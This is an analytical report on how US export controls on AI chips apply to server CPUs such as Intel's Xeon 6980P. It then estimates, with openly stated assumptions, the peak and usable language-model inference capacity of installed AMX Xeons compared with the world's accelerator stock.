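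If Note 2 or Note 3 excludes a chip from 3A090, Note 4 also excludes it from the .z paragraphs. If a chip is covered, the controls also extend to the machines that contain it, because the computer entries include 4A090 and their own .z paragraphs. If the 6980P is covered, a company that ships ordinary database servers with that processor could be shipping controlled AI hardware.

Intel lists the 6980P as 5A992.C, the mass-market code, not as .z. This conflicts with the result at all-core turbo, for several possible reasons.

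Intel may regard Note 3 as a complete list. This is probably the simplest explanation for the code, since it requires no assumptions about clock speeds or die areas and would apply equally to every other Xeon. A .z code on any Xeon would be strong evidence against it.

Another possibility is that Intel calculates TPP at a lower clock. But even at the base clock, the 6980P falls under paragraph b unless its dies are large enough to bring its performance density below 1.6. Intel knows the exact die area, so it could easily settle this point.

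BIS may also have given Intel an answer in private. Companies can ask the agency for a classification or an advisory opinion, and the public does not normally see the reply. Intel's product page is weak evidence against this. In the field for a BIS classification ruling number, Intel entered "740.17B1", which refers to a paragraph of the encryption rules that lets companies classify many products themselves. Intel therefore probably chose the code without a ruling, but an advisory opinion would not necessarily appear in that field.

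Finally, the export code may have little to do with the AI chip limits. Intel adds its own suffixes to export codes for internal processing, and its table of suffixes lists C for mass-market approval but has no Z. If the C in "5A992.C" is one of these suffixes, it records the chip's encryption status and may not show whether the AI chip controls apply. An outdated listing is less likely, since Intel launched the 6980P in 2024, after the .z paragraphs came into force.

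Intel calls its classifications "strictly a recommendation" and says they are not legal or export advice. It does not guarantee their accuracy, so a reseller who relies on the listing bears the risk that it is wrong. The listing is decent evidence of how the largest maker of these chips classifies them, but it does not bind BIS. For a shipment of 6980Ps to China, asking BIS for an advisory opinion is safer.

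### The presumption at the foundry

A dealer can look up the core count and clock speed of a finished Xeon, but a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, often knows only what the customer says a chip will do. In its January 2025 rule, which the February text corrects, BIS gave several reasons not to rely on this. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer may also order modest dies and have another company package them into a faster chip. BIS wrote that it had seen persistent attempts at evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

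BIS's earlier warning sign, based on 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, missed most CPUs. It also missed chips with fewer transistors, which BIS found could also reach the 3A090 limits.

The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls under paragraph a and is for data centres. "Advanced" means made on a 16/14-nanometre process or better, or with non-planar transistors, so practically every current server CPU qualifies, with or without a matrix engine. The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, so dealers and cloud providers classify chips in the usual way.

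As BIS first wrote the rule, a foundry could overcome the presumption by any of these routes:

- An approved or authorised chip designer provides a datasheet or statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, which shows that the chip is not in paragraph a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
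- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation about the transistor count.

A chip does not qualify for any of the routes merely because it is a CPU. This is some evidence that BIS focuses on performance rather than chip type, although a presumption meant for chips of unknown purpose could hardly work otherwise.

Large server CPUs will usually need the designer's statement. A foundry may estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. At an illustrative 100 million per square millimetre, a CPU reaches 30 billion transistors with 300 square millimetres of advanced silicon (own arithmetic), little more than a third of the largest die a lithography machine can print. The estimate includes caches and memory controllers, and BIS acknowledges that it may be well above the true count. In close cases, the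 foundry can use design software to get a better estimate.

The designer of a CPU like the 6980P could truthfully state a TPP above or below 4,800, depending on the clock speed used, and only the lower figure would keep the chip out of paragraph a. The foundry may have no published figure to check the statement against.

The initial list of approved designers had 33 names. It included Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, which are most of the companies in SemiAnalysis's survey of data centre CPUs. It did not include Arm, Ampere or Tachyum. A designer not on the list can count as authorised if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, has no location or ownership ties to Macau or D:5 countries, and agrees to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. This status is temporary. BIS (2026) moved the deadline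 for applying to become an approved designer from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorised for another 180 days, until about the end of June 2027.

National Law Review reports that the November 2026 rule removes both routes based on transistor count for designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries or the five newly added countries. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised instead. Companies headquartered in D:5 countries are ineligible for either status, so a Chinese designer seems to have no way left to overcome the presumption. Even a small Chinese CPU with no matrix engine would then need a licence if a foreign foundry subject to US rules made it on a 14-nanometre process.

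Designers in friendly countries can have trouble too. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The rule also requires a licence for any destination when a foundry transfers a chip covered by paragraph a for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

The rules for CPUs are now much stricter at the factory than at the point of sale. A start-up's server CPU is treated as an AI chip until someone with the right status vouches that it isn't one, while Intel lists finished Xeons under a mass-market code on its website.

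### Destinations

Under the February 2025 text, exporting a paragraph b CPU to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 requires a licence or an exception, unless the country also belongs to one of two groups of close partners. The same text required a licence to export paragraph a chips to any country. That worldwide requirement came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce and formally rescinded in November 2026. Destination controls are now based on the country groups again, with additions.

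The November 2026 rule took effect on 19 November and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. The Secretary of Commerce may designate more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The requirement covers 3A090 and 4A090 products and the related .z entries, so it applies to a Xeon classified as 5A992.z but not to one classified as 5A992.c.

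BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. No licence is needed if the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the parties file monthly reports. The reports must include the product name, quantity, exact export code and TPP. An American cloud company that sends 6980P servers to its own data centre in Singapore would therefore have to decide on a TPP for them, if the chip is covered at all. Malaysia's inclusion could also affect chip packaging, but a manufacturing exception is still available in some circumstances.

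A licence may also be required because of where a company is based, even if the hardware is shipped elsewhere. BIS controls AI hardware exported "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and it now maintains that this has always included exports on such a company's behalf. Holland & Knight gives two examples from the rule's preamble: the company buys the hardware, directly or indirectly, or it remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. On this reading, the rule would cover a Chinese firm's purchase of covered Xeons through a European reseller.

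### Licensing policy for China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny licence applications to export advanced AI chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for commercially available products with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the applicant meets certain conditions (BIS, 2026). The agency names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

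Every Xeon in these calculations is far below the TPP ceiling, even at its maximum turbo speed, and server CPUs are also well below the memory limit. So a 6980P in paragraph a could receive the same kind of review as a leading AI accelerator, while a slightly slower Xeon in paragraph b could go through NAC with a notification and a 25-day wait.

The January policy applies to end users located in China and Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Brazil would not clearly qualify for it, and would be subject to the new destination rule and the control on exports for Chinese companies. If Intel's mass-market classification is right, none of these AI chip requirements applies to the 6980P. The exporter would still have to screen the customer against US restricted-party lists and check for military use.

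## Estimating the peak AI throughput of installed server CPUs

Intel has sold millions of Xeons with AMX since 2023, but there is no public count of how many are in service or how fast they are together. Anyone who wants a total has to build it from sales figures:

H100 equivalents = processors in service × average INT8 TOPS per processor ÷ 1,979

The formula divides by the H100's peak speed, in TOPS, for dense 8-bit matrix operations. For an assumed 10 million processors at 250 TOPS each, it gives about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts accelerators into H100 equivalents the same way, so the CPU and accelerator totals are comparable, at least nominally.

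The central estimate for the peak AI throughput of installed server CPUs is about 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of September 2026. It replaces assumed inputs with sourced ones where sources exist, but some inputs have no public source. The most serious gap is the average number of cores per chip. All totals below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

### Which server CPUs have a matrix engine

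Intel's main data centre line, Xeon SP (Scalable Processor), has had AMX since Sapphire Rapids launched in January 2023 (Intel, 2023). The next generation, launched that December, also has it, as do the Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

Xeons with efficiency cores do not have AMX. For the first of these chips, code-named Sierra Forest, Intel lists only AVX2, an older and narrower set of vector instructions, and a version of VNNI. The newer Clearwater Forest generation includes the 264-core Xeon 6980E+, which came out in the second quarter of 2026. Intel's product page for it lists AVX2 as the only instruction set extension. If each efficiency core does half as much per cycle as a core with AVX-512 and VNNI (an assumption based on the narrower registers), all 264 together match about 17 AMX cores at the same clock speed.

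AMD's EPYC processors through the 9005 series also do their AI arithmetic on vector units. ACE, the matrix instruction set that AMD and Intel have agreed on, is meant for later chips. The estimate assumes that no EPYC sold by September 2026 had a matrix engine.

Arm server chips are easy to misclassify because many have instructions with "matrix multiply" in the name. The Neoverse cores that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use can multiply very small blocks of numbers in ordinary vector registers, producing a two-by-two grid of results at a time. These instructions make the vector unit faster, but they aren't part of SME, which has separate storage for a much larger grid. The newer Kunpeng 920 chips that Chen and Chen name seem to be the only server CPUs in use with SME. The total excludes them for lack of a shipment figure. Each million of these chips would add about 100,000 H100 equivalents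 if they were as fast as the average AMX Xeon.

### Shipments since 2023

Jon Peddie Research publishes unit counts for server CPUs, while most press reports on the CPU market quote only percentages from Mercury Research. Peddie (2026), in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year*, gives 8.13 million server CPUs for the third quarter of 2026, 7.83 million for the second quarter and 6.59 million for the third quarter of 2025. These figures cover only Intel and AMD.

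The firm's growth rates make it possible to work backwards from there:

- Shipments in the third quarter of 2025 were up 13.7% on the year, according to Khan, in *CPU Shipments Saw Noticeable Growth In Third Quarter*. That puts the third quarter of 2024 at 5.80 million.
- PC Gamer's *AMD's desktop CPU market share climbs almost 10 percent from last year* has the fourth quarter of 2025 up 6.5% on the quarter and 13.6% on the year, which gives 7.02 million for that quarter and 6.18 million for the same quarter of 2024.
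- For early 2025, Peddie (2025), in *First-quarter client CPU shipments decreased 14% from last quarter*, reports rises of 4% on the quarter and 26% on the year. Peddie (2025), in *Second-quarter client CPU shipments increased 8% from last quarter*, reports 0.6% and 22%.
- The earliest quarter within reach is the last of 2023, at 5.83 million. It follows from the 6% yearly growth in Peddie (2025), in *4th-quarter client CPU shipments increased 8% from last quarter*.

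The yearly growth rate gives server CPU shipments of 5.30 million for the second quarter of 2024, which agrees closely with the 5.29 million given by the 3.8% quarterly rise in I-Connect007's *Server CPUs Shipments Up 3.8% On-Quarter in Q2*.

| Server CPUs shipped (millions) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.4 (assumed) | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 (interpolated) |
| Second quarter | 5.4 (assumed) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
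| Third quarter | 5.4 (assumed) | 5.8 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| Fourth quarter | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.0 | |
| Total before rounding | 22.0 | 22.4 | 26.5 | 23.4 |

The gap in 2023 matters less than it seems because AMX chips were new that year and made up a small share of sales.

### How many of these are AMX Xeons

The total since 2023 is about 94 million chips, but most of them have no matrix engine. The first step is to subtract AMD's chips. AMD's share of server units was 27.2% in early 2025, 30% at the end of that year and 33.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record*. It reached 35.5% by the third quarter, according to Mercury's figures in TechRadar's *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time*. For 2023 and 2024, the estimate uses an assumed Intel share of about 75%, consistent with the statement in heise online's *Processors*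 that AMD's server business has grown steadily for years.

A large part of Intel's count isn't Xeon SP either. In *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026), Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, says the server category also includes networking and storage products. These probably include Intel's low-power Xeon D chips, which CRN's *5 Big Points About 5th-Gen Intel Xeon CPUs* describes as meant for networking and edge uses.

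Xeon SP's share of Intel's server units follows from Mercury's figures. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD had 35.5% of all server units but 46.8% of a narrower market containing only EPYC and Xeon SP. So for every 100 server CPUs, 35.5 were AMD's, and the narrower market contained 35.5 ÷ 0.468, or about 76. The remaining 40 or so were Xeon SPs, which is 63% of Intel's units. The same calculation gives 61% for the second quarter, and the estimate uses 61% for every year.

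The last step, estimating the share of Xeon SPs with AMX, is the weakest. The share has to be assumed because neither Mercury's published shares nor Peddie's counts separate Xeon generations. It has to start low, because data centres kept buying older Xeons in 2023. It should be high by 2026, when Lilly reported that Xeon 6 was among the fastest-growing products in Intel's history. But it shouldn't reach 100%, because the Xeon 6 name also covers efficiency-core chips, which lack AMX.

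| Year | All x86 server CPUs (millions) | Intel's share | Xeon SP (millions) | Assumed share with AMX | AMX Xeons (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22.0 | 76% | 10.2 | 30% | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 22.4 | 75% | 10.2 | 65% | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 26.5 | 72% | 11.6 | 80% | 9.3 |
| 2026, nine months | 23.4 | 66% | 9.4 | 85% | 8.0 |
| Total | 94.3 | | 41.5 | 65% | 27.0 |

TechRadar warns that Mercury and Jon Peddie Research define their categories differently, so multiplying one firm's shares by the other's units gives only a rough result. The CPU count can be checked against server shipments. *Market Share*, a summary from the research firm Gartner (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), puts these at 2.94 million in the second quarter of 2025. Peddie's full count for that quarter would mean an average of 2.2 CPUs per server, too many for a market made up mostly of machines with one or two. Counting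 only EPYC and Xeon SP gives 1.6, which is plausible.

IDC, another market research firm, gives no unit count, but its revenue and average prices imply one. The figures in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) imply that about 4.5 million servers shipped in the second quarter of 2026, excluding machines with accelerators other than GPUs. This gives 1.3 EPYC or Xeon SP chips per server. IDC's growth rates imply about 4 million servers a year earlier, a third more than Gartner's count for the same quarter. Because the server counts differ by this much, this check can detect an error of a factor of two but not one of 15%.

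### How many are still in service

Few AMX Xeons should have left service yet, since the oldest are less than four years old. Intel said in January 2023 that over 100 million Xeons were installed in servers and networking equipment (release reprinted in ASBIS's *Intel highlights broad industry adoption across all major CSPs*). That is about six years of sales at the 2023 rate of about 17 million Intel server chips a year. Even if Intel sold 25 million a year before then, the average chip would have stayed in use for about four years.

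Delays before chips enter service matter more. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* notes that CPU shipments run months ahead of sales of the systems that contain them. Of the 27 million AMX Xeons, roughly 2.7 million shipped in the latest quarter, so many of those were probably still in warehouses or half-built servers at the end of September. In the central case, 90% of the chips, or about 24.3 million, are in service.

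### The average chip

With AMX, a chip's peak INT8 throughput in TOPS is 2.048 times its number of cores times its clock speed in gigahertz. No source gives sales-weighted averages for core count or clock speed, only lists of models. Sapphire Rapids came in nearly 50 models with up to 60 cores, according to Wccftech's *Intel 4th Gen Xeon CPUs Official*. Intel makes the performance-core Xeon 6 in four die configurations, with up to 16, 48, 86 and 128 cores.

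Prices suggest that the typical buyer doesn't choose top-end processors. According to Stolarski and colleagues, the average server without an accelerator sold for about $9,800 in the second quarter of 2025. Intel's recommended price for a single 6980E+ is $9,850. Large buyers get discounts, but the average machine plainly doesn't hold two flagship processors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* provides further evidence. In the first quarter of 2026, AMD took 46.2% of revenue with about a third of the units, so its average chip brought in about 1.7 times as much as Intel's. Part of that difference comes from Intel's cheap networking chips, so it is weaker evidence about Xeon SP than it seems.

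The central case assumes 40 cores at 2.5 gigahertz, which gives 205 TOPS. This clock speed is between the base and all-core turbo speeds of the Xeons in the earlier calculations, because few chips are likely to sustain full turbo speed while running AMX.

### Low, central and high cases

The last column of the table shows the result when one input moves between its low and high values and the others stay at their central values.

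| Input | Low | Central | High | Result if only this input changes (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon SPs shipped since 2023 | 35 million | 41.5 million | 48 million | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Share with AMX | 50% | 65% | 80% | 1.9 to 3.1 |
| Share in service | 80% | 90% | 95% | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| Average cores | 28 | 40 | 52 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Average clock (GHz) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.0 |
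| **Millions of H100 equivalents** | **0.9** | **2.5** | **5.9** | |

The lowest and highest estimates are unlikely because they require every input to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 1.5 to 3.8 million is more reasonable. Even that may be slightly too wide, because chips with more cores usually run at lower clocks. In Supermicro's list, the 128-core 6980P has 78% more cores than the 72-core 6960P, but its peak speed at base clock is only 32% higher.

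The average number of cores affects the estimate most, followed by the share of Xeon SPs with AMX. Both are assumptions, and the inputs with the best sources affect it less. Intel's own breakdown of its sales by model would therefore improve the estimate a great deal, while more precise shipment data would help very little.

### Using a flagship as the average

The table multiplies the 24.3 million AMX Xeons in the central case by the speed of a well-known flagship model. Flagships have the best-documented specifications, but they may not be representative of the installed chips.

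| Chip taken as the average | INT8 TOPS | Total (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cores at 2.5 GHz (central case) | 205 | 2.5 |
| Xeon 8480+, all-core turbo | 344 | 4.2 |
| Xeon 6980P, base clock | 524 | 6.4 |
| Xeon 6980P, all-core turbo | 839 | 10.3 |

Treating the 6980P at all-core turbo as typical makes the total four times too large. It can't be typical of the whole group, because Intel launched it in 2024 and more than a third of the AMX Xeons in the central case shipped before 2025.

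Counting every x86 server CPU sold since 2023 as an AMX Xeon is a similar mistake. With 90% of them in service at 205 TOPS each, those 94 million chips would equal 8.8 million H100s. Making both mistakes gives about 36 million H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's figure for all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025.

### Chips without a matrix engine

Server CPUs without matrix engines can also run AI models, but more slowly. A generous assumption is that all of them perform 256 INT8 operations per core per cycle, the rate of AVX-512 with VNNI. Some are slower, including the efficiency-core Xeons.

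| Group, shipped since 2023 | Chips (millions) | Assumed average | INT8 TOPS each | Millions of H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC | 26 | 64 cores at 3.0 GHz | 49 | 0.65 |
| Xeon SP without AMX | 14 | 32 cores at 2.5 GHz | 20 | 0.15 |
| Arm | 9 | 80 cores at 2.8 GHz | 57 | 0.26 |

With 90% in service, these add up to about 1 million H100 equivalents. The table leaves out Intel's networking and storage chips and everything sold before 2023.

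The Arm row is the least certain. TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises* reports that Arm reached a record 13.6% of server CPUs in the second quarter of 2026. Mercury cautions that its Arm estimates are less reliable because nobody reports Arm chip revenue centrally. The row's figure of 9 million assumes that Arm's share has averaged 9% since 2023.

AMD has shipped almost as many EPYC chips since 2023 as Intel has AMX Xeons, but the EPYC chips contribute only about a quarter as much peak throughput. The gap would narrow quickly if AMD added ACE to its server chips.

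### Comparison with the accelerator stock

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the most recent world total for accelerators. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were operating, if chips take three months to install. The AMX Xeons shipped by the same date equal about 2 million H100s, or a tenth of the accelerator total sold.

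That is a little more than the 1.74 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI was using at the time for research, training and serving its products. So the CPU capacity isn't trivial, but it's spread over millions of servers that mostly do other work.

Epoch AI reports that the accelerator stock tripled in 2025 and that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The stock was therefore about 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2023. For 2026, Epoch AI expects growth close to that of 2025, though it also says spending trends suggest between a doubling and a tripling. The last row uses both.

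| Date | AMX Xeons shipped (millions of H100 equivalents) | Accelerators sold (millions of H100 equivalents) | Xeons as a percentage of accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 18% |
| End of 2024 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 15% |
| End of 2025 | 2.0 | 20 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 2.8 | 34 to 46 | 6 to 8% |

The CPU share is falling, even though more AMX Xeons ship every year. The table uses 205 TOPS for every chip, which slightly overstates the throughput of early Xeons and understates that of recent ones. If the average core count instead rose from 32 in 2023 to 48 in 2026, the share would still fall, from about 15% to between 6% and 9%.

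The drop from 2023 to 2024 is small enough to be an artefact of the assumed AMX shares, but the later decline is hard to attribute to errors in the assumptions. For the CPU share to have stayed at 10% in 2026, the average AMX Xeon sold that year would have needed 330 to 620 TOPS, depending on how fast the accelerator stock grew. Even the lower figure is close to the all-core turbo peak of a 56-core Xeon 8480+.

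Leaving AMX Xeons out of a world total for AI compute therefore causes an error of 6 to 8%, measured by peak speed. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the omission matters little for the world total. It could matter much more for a country or company with many servers and few accelerators.

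## Converting peak throughput into usable language-model inference

A Xeon 6980P has 42% of an H100's peak TOPS, but its maximum speed when generating text for a single user is about 25% of the H100's. Peak TOPS don't account for the time the matrix engines spend waiting for memory, other cores or slower parts of the program.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Engineers use the roofline model to find out which part of a chip holds a program back. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI chip designs, gives the formula:

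Highest possible speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. A program must perform about 1,000 operations per byte to keep the 6980P's matrix engines busy (our calculation, from 839 TOPS and 845 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth).

Prefill, when the model processes the prompt, easily requires that many operations. A 1,000-token prompt takes 2,000 operations for each 8-bit weight, so arithmetic speed limits prefill.

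During decode, when the model writes its answer, it performs only 2 operations per byte read from memory for a single user. At that rate, memory bandwidth limits a 6980P to 1.7 TOPS, or 0.2% of the chip's peak.

A matrix engine hardly helps when a CPU is decoding for one user. With AMX switched off, the 6980P's vector units would still peak at about 105 TOPS, about 60 times what one user's decode can use. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in a typical modern CPU with about 1 trillion operations a second and 50 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. That CPU needs 20 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, but decoding with 4-bit weights provides only 4. TPP counts only arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how fast a CPU answers one user.

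### The bandwidth ceiling

According to *Intel Xeon 6980P "Granite Rapids" Linux Benchmarks* (Larabel, 2024), the 6980P has 12 memory channels and supports either ordinary memory at 6,400 million transfers a second or faster modules at 8,800 million. Each transfer carries 8 bytes, so the faster modules give 12 × 8,800 million × 8 bytes, which is 844.8 gigabytes a second.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for each token. If a model has 30 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, the processor has to read 30 gigabytes per token. The 6980P can therefore generate at most 28 tokens a second for one user, or about 20 with the ordinary memory.

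Software can raise total output by batching, which advances many users' answers by one token in the same pass through the weights. Each token takes 60 billion operations, so peak compute throughput allows about 14,000 tokens a second. Reaching that limit would take about 500 simultaneous sequences. The table compares this with an H100 (own calculations, assuming the SXM version with 3,350 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth).

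| | Xeon 6980P | H100 | Xeon as a percentage of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 845 | 3,350 | 25% |
| Ceiling for one user (tokens/s) | 28 | 112 | 25% |
| Peak INT8 TOPS | 839 | 1,979 | 42% |
| Arithmetic ceiling (tokens/s) | 13,980 | 32,980 | 42% |
| Sequences needed to reach it | 497 | 295 | |

The figure of 500 leaves out the cache of intermediate results that a model stores for each sequence. Because every sequence has its own cache, attention (the step that uses earlier text) stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. For 500 sequences of 1,000 tokens, the processor would read about 65 gigabytes of cache at every step, compared with 8 gigabytes of weights (own arithmetic).

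In a mixture-of-experts model, different sequences in a batch need different experts, so a large batch reads most of the model, not just 30 gigabytes of it. But the figure of 500 sequences also assumes that the matrix engines run at peak speed. If they sustain a tenth of that, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 50 sequences.

### Measured speeds

A tenth is about right. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo ThinkSystem SR650 V4 with Intel Xeon 6* (2025) reports results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark with standard rules, for a server with two 86-core Xeon 6787P chips and no GPU. The server ran Llama 3.1 8B, which summarized news articles of about 870 tokens in up to 128 tokens each. It generated about 777 tokens a second when the software could schedule the work freely, and 276 when it had to meet response-time limits.

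Most of the arithmetic went into reading the articles. Counting input and output tokens, and assuming 128 tokens per answer, the server handled about 6,060 tokens a second in the faster test. That takes about 97 trillion operations a second, or 9% of the two chips' INT8 peak at 3.2 gigahertz (own arithmetic). Lenovo doesn't state the precision. If the model ran in BF16, it would have used 17% of the chips' BF16 peak.

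Other measurements of AMX are similar. *DualPace* (2026) cites tests in which AMX reached 20 trillion operations a second on a Sapphire Rapids chip and 40 trillion on a Granite Rapids chip, the generation that includes the 6980P. *CoX-MoE* (2026) gives Sapphire Rapids a BF16 peak of about 144 trillion operations a second per processor. If the two papers refer to similar chips, the measured Sapphire Rapids speed is about 14% of peak.

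Decode comes closer to its own limit, at least with good software. Li and Lu (2026), in *Weight Placement Is Not Enough*, tested a server with two 52-core Xeon 8555C chips and measured a total memory bandwidth of 610 gigabytes a second. They ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model whose weights take only three values and fit in 2 bits each, so generating each token required reading 2.19 gigabytes. Memory bandwidth therefore limited decode to about 279 tokens a second. The fastest existing program they found reached 102 tokens a second, and their own reached 207.

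The main obstacle was coordinating the cores. Each processor in such a server has its own memory and reads the other processor's memory more slowly. Li and Lu therefore stored every weight in the memory nearest the cores that would use it, but the cores still spent 20 to 48% of the time waiting for one another at synchronization points.

LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025) has results for much larger models. These are vendor results, since Intel engineers ran the tests, but the post describes the settings in detail. The table shows them alongside Li and Lu's. All rows are for a single request, and the ceilings are this report's own calculations.

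| Processors | Model and precision | Measured tokens/s | Bandwidth ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Xeon 8555C | Llama 8B, 2 bits | 207 | 279 | 74% |
| One Xeon 6980P | Llama 3.2 3B, BF16 | 59 | 141 | 42% |
| Two Xeon 6980P | Llama 70B, INT8 | 13 | 24 | 54% |
| Two Xeon 6980P | Qwen3-235B (22 billion active), INT8 | 19 | 77 | 25% |
| Two Xeon 6980P | DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion active), INT8 | 15 | 46 | 32% |

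The two mixture-of-experts models are furthest below their ceilings. LMSYS reports 85% bandwidth efficiency for the code that processes the experts, but each token also passes through attention and other steps, and LMSYS says Python adds considerable delay when there are few requests. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 generates 15 tokens a second, which is fast enough to read along with.

Prefill on the same machine was further from its limit. Llama 70B took 2.6 seconds to process a 1,024-token prompt, or about 54 TOPS, which is 3% of peak (own arithmetic). A single prompt provides little work to divide among 256 cores, so larger batches should get closer to peak.

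Results for other CPUs are hard to find. Intel describes itself as the only server processor vendor that submits stand-alone CPU results to MLPerf.

GPUs also fall short of their peak throughput, but by less. Nvidia reported in 2024 that its B200 generated 11,264 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, 3.7 times as many as an H100, so an H100 generated about 3,040. Generating those tokens alone used 22% of the H100's 8-bit peak, and the true share is higher because the chip also had to process the prompts. Converting CPUs into H100 equivalents by peak TOPS therefore overstates their inference capacity by a factor of two or more.

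### How much of the fleet is available

Turning the installed AMX Xeons' peak of about 2.5 million H100 equivalents into an estimate of usable capacity takes three discounts.

**Busy servers.** The central case assumes that half the fleet's capacity is idle, with a range of 25 to 70%. This is a guess, and it is the least reliable number in the estimate. It may be too high, because a database can leave its cores idle while keeping busy the memory channels that decode needs. Much of the idle time probably falls at night, when fewer people want answers, and cloud companies hold some capacity back for sudden demand.

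Llama 3.1 8B needs 8 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight, plus roughly as much again for the caches of 64 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Many servers can spare that. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 671 gigabytes, and Intel's test machine had 1,536 gigabytes. For a small model, the central case assumes that 70% of the idle capacity is on servers with enough free memory, with a range of 40 to 90%.

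**Software.** *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) compared programs for running Llama 2 7B on a 32-core Xeon. The fastest was Intel's extension to PyTorch, a common AI toolkit. vLLM took 50% longer, and Hugging Face's library took twice as long. In the LMSYS tests, the new software generated tokens two to four times as fast as llama.cpp. The central case assumes 60% of the speed of well-tuned software, with a range of 40 to 90%. An owner can remove this discount, unlike the other two, by updating the software.

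Multiplied together, the central values leave 21% of the fleet's capacity.

### The growth of AI agents

Spare CPU capacity may shrink as more companies use AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by calling tools such as web search or a command line. The model usually runs on a GPU and the tools on a CPU. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that tools on the CPU took up to 88% of the total time in agent workloads that rely heavily on them. Faster GPUs raise that share because they shorten only the model's running time.

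But 88% is the highest figure in the study, and it measures elapsed time, not how busy the cores were. A tool waiting for a web page takes time but does almost no computing. The CPU also has idle periods because agents repeatedly alternate between inference on the GPU and work on the CPU, according to *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026). Running other jobs in those periods is viable, according to the paper, if there is useful work on the same machine.

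Agents therefore probably reduce spare capacity and break what remains into shorter gaps, but neither paper measures the effect across a fleet. If the idle share fell from 50% to 35%, every central estimate below would fall by 30%.

### Power cost

Electricity is cheap per token when a server handles many requests at once. Lenovo Press' *Power Efficient LLM Inference with Intel Xeon 6 Processors* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in BF16 with up to 128 users. At 128 users, servers with the 32-core Xeon 6732P produced about 4 million tokens per kilowatt-hour, and those with the 96-core 6972P produced about 8 million. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens costs 1.3 to 2.5 cents.

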